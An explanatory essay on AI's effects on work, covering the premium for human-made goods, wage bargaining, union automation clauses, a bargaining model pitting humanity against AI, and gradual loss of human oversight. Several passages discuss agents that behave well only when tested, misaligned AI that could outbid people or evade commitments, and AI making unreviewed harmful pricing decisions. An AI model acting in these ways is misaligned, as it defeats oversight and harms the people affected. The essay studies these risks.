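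The researchers did not tell participants whether they were dealing with a person or AI, or ask them to guess. The experiments therefore show that AI can persuade people, but not that people would trust it if they knew it was AI. Donors who knew might have given less, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. All the conversations were between strangers, so a canvasser the donor already knew might have done better. AI's effect on giving had disappeared by the time participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

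People often trust work less when they learn that AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also describes a study in which readers preferred news articles they believed a person had written, even though readers who didn't know the source had found computer-written articles more credible. People can therefore keep trusting human work more even after it stops being better.

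A preference for human work may not last long once people can compare the results with AI's. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants redesigned simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. A second AI model wrote the instructions for other games, without being able to test the result. Buyers spending real money offered an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play people's. They also offered less for games by professional designers and other creative workers than for the AI's.

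Amateur designers had predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game.

### Promises that no contract can spell out

Serôdio argues that employers and workers have to trust each other because contracts leave things out, and he thinks greater intelligence doesn't create this trust. Trust is a belief about how others will act, and a worker can't be sure that a firm will keep its promises. He accepts that better predictions can make contracts more complete, but only where both sides can see the relevant information.

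People often manage this problem by dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose a supplier earns $100 a month from a customer and could make $1,000 by cheating once, which would end the relationship. If an honest relationship has a 95% chance of surviving each month, the supplier can expect another $1,900 from it, so staying honest is more profitable. If the chance is only 85%, the supplier can expect only about $570 more and would earn more by cheating.

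The same calculation can lead a company that supplies AI agents to stay honest. It may have more to lose than any single worker, because one scandal could drive away thousands of customers. But reputation is a weak safeguard if the company can close down and sell the same agent under a new name.

Employers can also audit AI agents in ways they can't audit people. They can record everything an agent does and test a thousand copies with the same temptation before giving one access to the company's bank account. An audit may still miss an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one they audited.

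Workers have to trust a firm to keep its promises of promotion or a pension. AI agents need neither, which removes one side of the trust problem. Serôdio's argument therefore gives firms a good reason to keep people they already trust while AI remains unpredictable, but much less reason to hire young applicants, who haven't yet had a chance to earn that trust.

### Work that people value for being human

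The economist Daniel Susskind argues that people could still have paid work even if machines were more productive at every task. They might keep some work because of comparative advantage, and other work because buyers care about how it is done as well as the result.

One of his examples is chess, which has become more popular even though computers have outplayed the best people for decades, because spectators enjoy watching human beings push their limits. People may also value art because a person made it, or want comfort from someone who can feel their distress as well as understand it. Some people have a moral objection to machines in certain roles, and think a human judge ought to pass sentence even if a machine would reach better decisions.

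Susskind warns that people can confuse the result they want with the way they have always obtained it. Many shoppers who used to deal with friendly cashiers turned out to be content to pay a machine. He also expects tastes to change. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if AI became good enough, and audiences might even come to prefer music by machines.

Alex Imas is more optimistic about how much work this preference could support. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defines the "relational sector" as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that spending will move into this sector as AI makes everything else cheaper. Farming's share of American workers fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today for similar reasons: farms became more productive, and people spent most of their extra income on other things.

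He cites research that attributes over three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and most of the rest to changes in prices. Rich households' spending is consistent with this. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

Imas thinks this demand is hard to satisfy because people want what others can't have. In one of his experiments, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. In another, where people bid for art prints, exclusivity raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but of an AI-generated one by only 21%. If both prints would otherwise sell for $100, the exclusive versions would sell for $144 and $121, a human premium of 19%.

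This is good evidence of a premium for rare objects. It is weaker evidence of a premium for nurses and teachers, whom Imas also includes, because patients don't usually value a nurse more when other patients can't have one.

### What people say and what they pay

The preference for human work looks strong in surveys. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings lower for beauty and worth when they believed AI had made them. Researchers have found similar effects for music and news. They suggest people value the maker's effort, a connection with the maker, and the experience of a human mind.

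People who use AI even as an assistant may lose some of this goodwill. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that the bias against art with an AI label persisted even when AI had only helped a human artist. However, research reported by MIT Sloan found that people who knew the source of a piece of content favoured human work but showed no aversion to AI's.

The preference is much harder to find when people have to pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story by OpenAI's GPT-4. The half who knew that it was by AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than the half who believed that it was by an acclaimed author. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a typical story from the 50th percentile to about the 39th.

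The story stopped partway through, and participants could spend some of a 50-cent bonus to read the end. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, which could easily be chance. About 37% of participants said that human writing was worth more money to them, but the AI label made no clear difference to what these participants offered. The result might not apply to the decision to start a story, since everyone had already read enough to wonder how it ended.

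Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether buyers would pay more for a game if they knew a person had designed it. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, a difference that could again be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. But they played each game for about a minute and never met the designer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would choose a therapist or a favourite singer.

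The premium for human work also depends on buyers being able to tell which work is human. Buyers who saw no labels gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-made, and gave games designed by people 58%. Suppose readers would pay $14 for a novel by a person and $10 for one by AI. If half of the novels sold as human are fakes and readers can't tell which, they might offer only $12. A writer who needs $13 to cover her costs will then give up, even though readers would have paid $14 if they had known a person wrote her novel. Live performances and visits from a nurse are much harder to fake.

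### Can compute replace the human touch?

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. To defend this, he asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He doubts that many people would still insist on a human therapist. He also asks whether a parent would refuse better medical care for a sick child because AI lacked the human touch.

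In the model, the human touch increases the amount of compute needed to replace a worker, which raises the limit on her pay but doesn't remove it. If matching an ordinary therapist takes 5 units of compute and making up for the missing human touch takes another 15, a human therapist can earn at most the value of 20 units of compute, four times the limit without the human touch.

This reply is convincing when the buyer mainly wants a result, such as a child's recovery. It is less convincing for chess, because no amount of compute can make a machine a human player. But human chess players still need not be indispensable to economic growth, since Restrepo counts performing for others as possible accessory work.

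### How large could the sector be?

Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of these jobs exist because machines can't yet do the work, not because customers insist on a human. A narrower measure, which counts only arts, entertainment and recreation, is much smaller. Philip Trammell, writing for Forethought, notes that this sector makes up 1.1% of American GDP, and its wages less than 0.6%.

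Trammell shows that a small sector could still take over the economy, even if people had only a mild preference for human work. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and its price falls accordingly. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending changes as follows:

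| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because machines can also make new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Human services also take customers' time. If machines offer a much better evening out, people may turn down a human concert even when tickets are free.

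Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, even if labour's share falls. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects to using today's rich as a guide to the future. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost none of their income on performers.

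Trammell's history is a strong argument against expecting performers to dominate spending, but it doesn't show how many people would want a human teacher or carer. Even a large sector might not provide many workers with a good living, because a few stars could take most of the income.

### Who would pay?

Customers need an income to pay for human services. Vishnoi points out in *Who Pays for What Remains?* that if most income goes to the owners of AI, land and robots, everyone else can't live indefinitely by teaching, entertaining and caring for one another. Some of their money goes to the owners each time they buy food or electricity.

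A simple formula shows how much they would depend on outside customers:

W = G / (1 − h)

W is the total income of people who provide human services, h is the fraction they spend on one another's services, and G is what everyone else spends on those services. If h is a half, the workers earn $2 billion when the owners spend $1 billion, and $200 million when the owners spend $100 million. If the owners spend nothing, the workers eventually run out of money, however much they value one another's work.

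Imas expects the owners to keep spending, since billionaires already buy handmade clothes and art. Trammell thinks many will compete for status by owning companies or climbing the wealth rankings instead. People who invest their money also tend to get richer than those who spend it, so a growing share of wealth could end up with people who buy few human services. Taxes or workers' own investments could also pay for these services, but that money would depend on political decisions or on who owned the investments.

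### Power over the rest of production

Suppose human services make up a fifth of all spending and everyone who provides them stops work. If buyers will accept only a person, machines can't replace the strikers, so that fifth of output is lost until the strike ends. On the withdrawal test, these workers are partly indispensable. But power stations, farms and factories keep running, so their owners go without services such as concerts and restaurant meals, while the strikers may soon be unable to afford food.

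The strikers might win better pay, but they couldn't stop a factory or data centre they objected to. They might not even control their own services. Imas concedes that a tailor or teacher whose personal attention is valuable may still work for a company that owns the business and decides how to run it.

Some of these workers have more power today because other production depends on them. When childcare workers strike, parents have to stay home and the parents' employers lose output. Employers that no longer needed those parents could ignore the strike.

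## What happens to workers' bargaining power as AI becomes a substitute?

Workers can keep their jobs and still lose much of their bargaining power and the pay that goes with it. An employer that could use AI instead has less to lose if negotiations fail, so it can offer less. Unions at American ports and film studios have slowed this by restricting how employers may use machines. But their current contracts expire in 2030, and the unions will need leverage to renew them.

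### One worker and one firm

The mathematician John Nash published the standard solution to a two-party bargain in 1950. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together. The worker's outside option is 20, which is what she would get elsewhere, and the firm would earn nothing without her. Any wage between 20 and 100 is better for both than no agreement. Nash's solution is the wage w that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

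(w − 20) × (100 − w − f)

where f is what the firm could earn without the worker. When f is zero, the product is largest at a wage of 60, and each side gains 40.

Now suppose the firm could buy a machine that would leave it 40 after paying for the machine. Only 40 of the 100 is then a gain from reaching agreement, because the two sides could get 60 between them without it. The worker receives her 20 plus half the gain, so her wage is 40. A better machine lowers it further:

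| What a machine would leave the firm | Gain from agreement | Wage | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 75 | 5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The worker's wage can fall even if the firm doesn't buy the machine, as long as both sides know that it could. She loses her job only when the machine would leave the firm with more than 80, and by then her wage has already fallen by two thirds.

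The wage she could get elsewhere may fall too. If other employers can buy the same machine and would pay her only 10, a machine that leaves the firm with 75 lowers her wage to 17.5.

AI that makes the worker more productive has the opposite effect. If she and the firm could produce 140 with AI's help, and AI alone would leave the firm 40, her wage would be back at 60. Her pay depends on the gap between what the firm can earn with her and without her. This is why Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" is about AI that copies people rather than AI that helps them.

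### Bargaining as a group

A union changes what the employer stands to lose. At a hypothetical port terminal, ten crane operators together bring in 1,000 a day, and each could get 20 elsewhere. If one leaves, the others cover most of her work and the terminal loses only 24. If she bargains alone and splits the gain from staying equally with the terminal, she gets 22. If all ten threaten to leave together, the terminal stands to lose the full 1,000, and an equal split pays each of them 60.

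Automated cranes weaken that threat. If the cranes could bring in 750 a day without any of the ten operators, the operators would get 22.5 each by bargaining together, hardly more than one of them used to get by bargaining alone.

A small group of workers can have this kind of power. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. They are about 2% of the workers there, but they inspect the trucks and employees that enter the terminals. The employers' association said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026). Both ports had just recorded their busiest September ever. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, averting the strike (*Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA,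 Long Beach Ports*, 2026).

The 250 watchmen could threaten so much because all other work at the port depends on them. If cameras and software could check trucks at the gate equally well, they could stop very little of that work.

### Automation clauses at the ports

American dockworkers have used this kind of power to bargain over automation. In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) on the East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days. They returned to work after employers offered a 62% raise over six years, which would lift top hourly pay from $39 to $63. But the truce depended on reaching an agreement about automation by mid-January (Fortune, 2025).

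The union had said it would not accept automation or even semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive, but it settled for less. The contract rules out fully automated terminals and equipment until it expires in September 2030. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that the contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with a few people in a control room might not count as fully automated.

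Employers can keep adding semi-automated cranes, including at terminals that already have them, if they add one job per crane. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that this still takes less labour than working without the technology. In New Jersey, the new jobs are in maintaining the equipment, not operating it. The Port of Virginia, which has 116 of these cranes, plans to add 36 more.

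Fortune (2025) reports that nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract. They had reason to, since it raised their pay by about 8% a year and kept people in every terminal. But each new crane also increases what employers could earn during the next strike, so the union may have less leverage in 2030 than it had in 2024.

The experience of West Coast dockworkers suggests that machines are easier to restrict before they arrive. Their union had allowed automation in earlier contracts. When it later tried to offset the effects, it won a rule on how many mechanics automated terminals must have but had less success with its other demands, according to S&P Global. By then the employers owned the machines and could use them whether or not they made further concessions.

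### Actors and writers

Film studios can now use AI to copy a real performer (a "digital replica") or to generate one who isn't recognisable as any real person (a "synthetic"). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated over both in 2026, three years after its members and Hollywood's writers went on strike.

Many observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that studios pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, so that it would be no cheaper than an actor. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood. The studios refused. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios did not want contract terms for something they had yet to do, and that no union could have won an outright ban.

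Instead, the studios agreed not to give a human role to a synthetic unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A producer has to notify the union, bargain with it and show that a synthetic would be better than either an actor or a digital replica of one. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and ask for damages greater than the actor's fee.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says this uncertainty will deter studios, because an arbitrator might rule against them. He also expects each case to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule. Both risks make a synthetic less valuable to a studio, which strengthens actors' bargaining position. But a studio that expects to save $5 million with a synthetic might accept a month's delay and a one in ten chance of paying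 $10 million.

According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers also may not use an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without this rule, a studio could finish a film with copies of the people on strike. It covers replicas of real people, so actors rely on the separate rules about synthetics to stop studios from finishing films with AI performers who aren't based on anyone.

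Only 19% of SAG-AFTRA members voted on the contract, and 91% of those who voted approved it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract raises minimum pay by 3% a year for four years.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) reached its own four-year agreement within weeks, whereas in 2023 it held a long strike. Fortune (2026) called the deal a surprise. It keeps the AI protections from 2023. Studios must also now tell the guild if they license writers' work to train commercial AI systems, and the guild can ask to discuss payment but has no right to it. According to the WGA, a contraction in the industry had already cut jobs and strained the writers' health fund. A contract can set the terms on which studios hire writers, but it does little for writers whom no studio wants to hire.

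### Does policy matter more than technology?

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours stronger unions, argues that AI is not the main threat to workers' bargaining power. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame weak wage growth in the United States since 1979 on governments' decisions to let employers obstruct unions, leave the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerate high unemployment.

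Their argument starts from the difficulty of changing jobs. A worker who leaves has to search for a new employer, and may have to rearrange childcare and switch health insurance. Employers can therefore pay somewhat less than competition would require without losing all their workers. Many wages are possible for the same job, and unions, laws and the state of the economy help determine which one workers get.

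The late 1990s provide some evidence that technology was not what weakened workers. The internet spread and productivity grew quickly in those years, yet unemployment was low, employers had to compete for staff, and wages grew strongly.

Bivens and Zipperer also discuss the electronic "black box" that companies first installed in long-haul trucks to check that drivers took their rest breaks. Many companies now use it to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving, though the same records could prove that a driver had waited six hours at a port and should be paid for that time. Bivens and Zipperer think the much stronger truckers' union of the 1950s would have kept the device out.

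This is persuasive about a device that monitors drivers, because a trucking company that uses one still needs someone to drive. A driverless truck would weaken both the union's threat to strike and its members' position at work. The evidence from past decades has the same limitation, because it comes from a period when firms could do little without workers.

Nash's solution can be used to test how well EPI's policies would work if replacing people became cheap. The table starts from the earlier example, in which the worker could get 20 elsewhere:

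| Policy | Wage if a machine would leave the firm nothing | Wage if a machine would leave the firm 75 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 22.5 |
| A union wins three quarters of the gain instead of half | 80 | 23.75 |
| Better unemployment benefits raise the worker's outside option to 30 | 65 | No job, but she gets 30 in benefits |
| The government taxes the machine by 20 | 60 | 32.5 |

A stronger union raises a worker's wage by a third when the firm needs her, but by about 6% when a machine is nearly as good. In the second case, even a union that won the entire gain could raise her wage by only 25%. Better benefits still help her because they give her an income without the job. Taxing the machine works better than strengthening the union because it reduces what the firm could earn without her.

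So policy could still have a large effect on workers' incomes, but the policies that would matter most are different from those that the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) emphasises. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI might be an exception to the historical pattern, though they see no evidence of it yet. In a May 2026 webinar, EPI (2026) described its alarm about AI as "pretty low". It also suggested a tax on AI use and concluded that, if AI did devalue labour on a new scale, "ownership has to be redistributed", which is a very different remedy from better collective bargaining.

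### Humanity and AI as two parties

Mohseni applies bargaining theory to all of humanity on one side and all AI systems on the other. He assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals and that each population can affect how well the other does. The theory doesn't require AI to have feelings or the two sides to hold formal talks.

The two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. If people get a share x, their welfare is

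u = 1 − e^(−s·x)

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, s is 5 and people need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before.

The share of resources people can bargain for depends on θ, the fraction of its productivity that AI would keep without them. Suppose the AI's goals give no weight to human welfare. If it takes all the resources but gets no help from people, it produces θ times its maximum. If it leaves people a share x of the resources and they keep working, it produces 1 − x times its maximum. It therefore gains from an agreement only if x is less than 1 − θ.

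If θ is 0.7, the AI gains from any agreement that leaves people less than 30%. People need 20%, so there is room for a deal that benefits both sides. If θ is 0.85, the AI will give up less than 15%, which would leave people at least 16% worse off than before AI. Exchange alone can keep them as well off as before only while θ is below 0.8. (This assumes that people need no more than a fifth of the resources to keep working and maintain their institutions.)

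This limit doesn't depend directly on how powerful the AI is. An AI that produces a thousand times as much gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it could also produce a thousand times as much alone. Similarly, if a machine would leave the firm in the wage example with 75 of the 100, the firm will never pay a worker more than 25.

### What bargaining guarantees

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people that could be much less than they had before AI. They might lose a war, or AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and materials.

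Suppose people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if bargaining broke down. An AI with all the bargaining power would need to offer them only enough to keep the other half. If resources were five times as productive, this would take less than 8% of those resources. People would accept because refusing would leave them no better off. They would end up half as well off as before AI, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them.

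Mohseni also solved the model for more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining without concern for human welfare produced such a deal in only 37%. He cautions that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Suppose AI could produce 90% of its maximum without people, and people need 20% of the resources. Their help adds only 10%, so they would also have to be able to destroy more than another 10% of what the AI could produce. Being able to destroy 20% would be enough. But if AI became ten times as productive and people could do only as much damage as before, they could destroy only 2% of what it could produce.

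Mohseni concludes that once people have neither kind of leverage, they will stay as well off as before only if AI is aligned with them, meaning that its goals give enough weight to their welfare. This conclusion depends partly on assuming that, as AI improves, it will become more independent of people and the harm they could do to it will shrink in relative terms. The model doesn't prove either assumption.

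### When other people can do the same work

AI could depend on human work without any particular group of people benefiting from that dependence. Suppose an AI-run industry would lose $1 billion a year without someone to maintain its power lines, and either of two towns could do the job. Each town would otherwise earn $10 million. If one asks for $500 million, the other can win the contract by asking for $400 million. They would keep undercutting each other until the price fell to about $10 million, leaving the winner hardly better off than the loser.

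Mohseni proves this for any number of identical suppliers, however much the AI needs what they supply. He compares it with Restrepo's finding that wages settle at the value of the compute a worker saves. The result also answers hopes based on comparative advantage, because adding something to production isn't enough to keep people as well off as before if other people can undercut them.

The two towns could escape by negotiating together. With an equal split, they would get about half a billion dollars between them. Similarly, one union bargains for all 250 port watchmen. But a union of everyone who could do the work becomes harder to organise as more people can do it, and any group that stays outside can undercut its members.

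People who control something AI can't get elsewhere, such as computer chips, are in a much stronger position. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls such an input. They stay at least as well off as before unless AI could keep more than 92% of its productivity without them, even if its goals give no weight to their welfare. Everyone else needs a highly aligned AI to avoid becoming worse off even when that figure is only 50%. Much of this gap comes from his assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, so the example is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in reality.

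### Promises made before power shifts

People could try to secure good terms now, while AI still needs them. But a side that is getting stronger can't easily commit to keeping today's terms. Suppose people have welfare of 80 today and could keep it by halting the development of more independent AI. Letting development continue would create enough wealth to give them 90. But if they expect the more powerful AI to renegotiate and leave them with 50, they will halt development, and both sides will miss out on the gains.

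A binding commitment would solve the problem, and Mohseni recommends making one while people can still halt the transition. After that, people would have to negotiate it from a weaker position than AI's. The commitment would also have to keep binding AI, which may later be clever enough to evade it.

The ILA's contract is a small commitment of this kind, since employers can't replace dockworkers with fully automated terminals before October 2030 even if the technology becomes good enough sooner. Courts and arbitrators that neither side controls can enforce a labour contract, but it is less clear who could enforce one against AI systems that no longer needed people.

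### Objections to the model

One objection is that growth will reduce the share of resources people need. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1% of them to be as well off as before. Mohseni agrees, but replies that the small size of that share doesn't give the AI a reason to leave it to them. If the AI is fully independent and its goals give no weight to people, it loses something with every unit of resources it leaves them.

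Growth still helps people more than this reply may suggest. When they need only 1%, exchange can keep them as well off as before until θ reaches 0.99 instead of 0.8, provided that 1% is also enough to sustain their work. And if AI's goals give even moderate weight to human welfare, a small sacrifice is easier to justify than a large one. Mohseni's most pessimistic result, that AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned, holds only if AI's goals always make more resources worth having, and he accepts that they may not.

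Competition among AI systems for human partners might also benefit people. In the model, it gives them the full value of their help, but that value is at most 1 − θ of the resources, so it disappears as AI becomes independent, however many systems compete.

Mohseni thinks AI with open-ended goals would want the same land and energy as people, and could outbid them for both. AI that doesn't need people might instead leave them alone, and he accepts that they would then lose nothing if bargaining failed.

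The last objection is that AI may remain a tool with no goals of its own. Mohseni replies that the other party is then whoever controls the AI, and the outcome depends on how much weight those people give to everyone else's welfare. This version of the model is more familiar to workers, who already bargain with the owners of machines. Owners who could produce almost as much without workers would have little economic reason to pay them well, though voters and the law might still require the owners to share what the machines produce.

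## How could people lose influence over economic decisions step by step?

People could lose influence over the economy as firms and shoppers let AI make one decision after another, until nobody could review those decisions or take them back. This could happen even if each step were sensible and nobody seized power. In early 2026, delegation to AI agents was most common in software development and still rare in most other work. Researchers disagree about whether delegating decisions to AI could eventually leave everyone powerless, even if AI did what its developers wanted.

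### How people steer the economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people keep the economy working for them. One is through deliberate choices, such as going on strike, boycotting companies, buying products that fit their values and refusing to work in industries they dislike.

The other kind of influence is implicit, and Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more. Production relies on people as workers and customers, so firms have to provide much of what people want even when nobody is trying to steer them. In rich countries, almost anyone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because customers earn money from their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP.

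Workers also limit what firms can do. A factory owner who wants to dump waste in a river needs somebody to do it, and some employees will refuse or tell the newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues expect harmful industries to have less trouble finding competent labor once they can use AI.

A single shopper or worker has almost no influence over the economy, but people together have a lot because they make most of its decisions. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of this collective influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

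### Why firms would hand over decisions

Competition is the first of four pressures that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Suppose a grocery chain makes $3 of profit on every $100 of sales. If a rival saves $2 per $100 by letting AI do its buying and pricing, it can cut its prices by 2%. The chain can either match the cut and make only $1, or lose customers. Its managers may therefore adopt the same AI even if they would rather keep the decisions themselves. If AI saved the rival only ten cents per $100, the managers could keep their human buyers for years.

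AI is also easier to scale up. A good human buyer needs years of training, but a chain with one good AI buyer can run a copy for every store and pay only for the compute. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms that can grow without hiring.

Gaps in regulation can make AI cheaper than a person even when it is no better at the job. Employers have to follow minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their staff, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. If a person and an AI system each cost $50,000 a year, but taxes and regulations add $10,000 for the person, the firm saves $10,000 by choosing AI. Governments could close this gap, as Utah has begun to do by requiring insurance for medical AI.

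The last pressure is that people and firms may cut investment in human skills before AI can replace those skills. If students expect AI to take over buying within five years, fewer will train as buyers, and the chain may close its training scheme. The resulting shortage of buyers gives the chain another reason to use AI, even if AI improves more slowly than expected. Earlier sections described how firms lose future experts by automating junior work, but firms can also lose them just because people expect automation.

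### From advice to decisions nobody can review

At first, the grocery chain's AI only gives advice. It suggests 100 orders a day, and the head buyer spends four minutes on each, which takes her nearly seven hours. She rejects about a dozen, often because she has information about the supplier that the AI lacks.

After a year of mostly good suggestions from the AI, the chain lets it propose 1,000 orders and price changes a day. Each takes effect at five o'clock unless the buyer objects. She would have about 24 seconds for each if she read them all, so she reads only the 50 that the AI marks as unusual. She can still stop any proposal, but the other 950 take effect without her having read them.

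Then rival chains start changing their prices every few minutes, and the AI has to respond, making 40,000 changes a day. Reviewing them all at the old pace would take more than 300 full-time buyers, and most of the prices would have changed again before anyone had read them. Managers now set targets for profit and waste and look at weekly averages. If raising the price of baby formula in towns with only one shop would increase profit, the AI may do it without any person having chosen that policy.

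By this stage, the chain depends on AI as it once depended on its staff, and it may find it hard to go back. Its junior buyers have left, and its suppliers have built their own systems around automatic orders. The board still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so might leave the shelves empty for weeks.

Customers still have some control, because the AI can't make money from food that nobody buys. They would lose much of that control if they let AI do their shopping too.

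### What AI agents buy

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what AI agents choose. Each agent saw eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four, and had to pick one that would suit a typical person. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how each affected the choice.

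Different models bought different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. If a million people left this choice to GPT-4.1 and then all switched to Claude Sonnet 4, sales of the watch would rise from about 250,000 to 450,000, even though people's tastes hadn't changed. Updating a model can have a similar effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted substantially, and it went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

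The researchers estimated how much position mattered with a standard model of choice, in which the probability of choosing product j is

P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

where U is a score based on the product's price, rating, position and so on. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score. A product there was therefore e^1.224, or about 3.4, times as likely to be chosen as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

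Sellers could exploit AI shoppers' habits. When another AI agent rewrote a product's description to appeal to these shoppers, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping.

These models are now old, and newer ones may have different biases. The agents also had no information about what the customer wanted. When Allouah and colleagues did specify a budget, colour or brand, the newest models they tested almost always followed the instructions. So shoppers who delegate lose control mainly over the details they don't specify. Those could add up over time, since few people have detailed preferences about products like staplers.

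### How much people have already delegated

The mock shop is evidence of how agents would choose, but it doesn't measure how often people let them. The best data on that come from software. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code, and found that people approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. New users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

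This resembles the grocery chain's second stage. But we can't tell from a 93% approval rate whether people were careless, because careful people would also approve most requests if the requests were usually reasonable. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the same research found little use of agents in other fields.

By 2024, UK financial firms had automated some decisions but kept people involved in most uses of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 55% of the ways firms used AI involved some automated decision-making, and only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey counted uses of AI rather than decisions, and a single autonomous trading or fraud system could make millions of decisions a day. The figures are also out of date. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI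 in financial services* (2026) reported that a new survey was under way, with results due by the end of the year.

According to a global survey of finance, traditional manual oversight doesn't suit AI, and errors become harder to detect as firms automate more decisions (Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*).

There is less evidence about hiring, pricing and investment in the wider economy. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists hiring, lending and insurance pricing among the decisions that algorithms already influence. But an algorithm can influence hiring by sorting job applications while a manager still makes every decision.

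In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people still guided most economic activity and had handed over only a small part of it, such as product recommendations, trading and logistics. Later evidence suggests that people delegate more as they gain experience, but it doesn't overturn that assessment.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two outcomes, including relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off, and may even get richer, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose total spending grows from 100 to 10,000 while spending that people direct grows from 100 to 300. People can buy three times as much, but their share of spending falls from 100% to 3%. Most of the rest might go to data centres and to projects that no person chose or understands.

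People's declining influence could go unnoticed in ordinary statistics, because GDP and living standards would both be rising. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, since people could no longer direct the economy towards goals they cared about.

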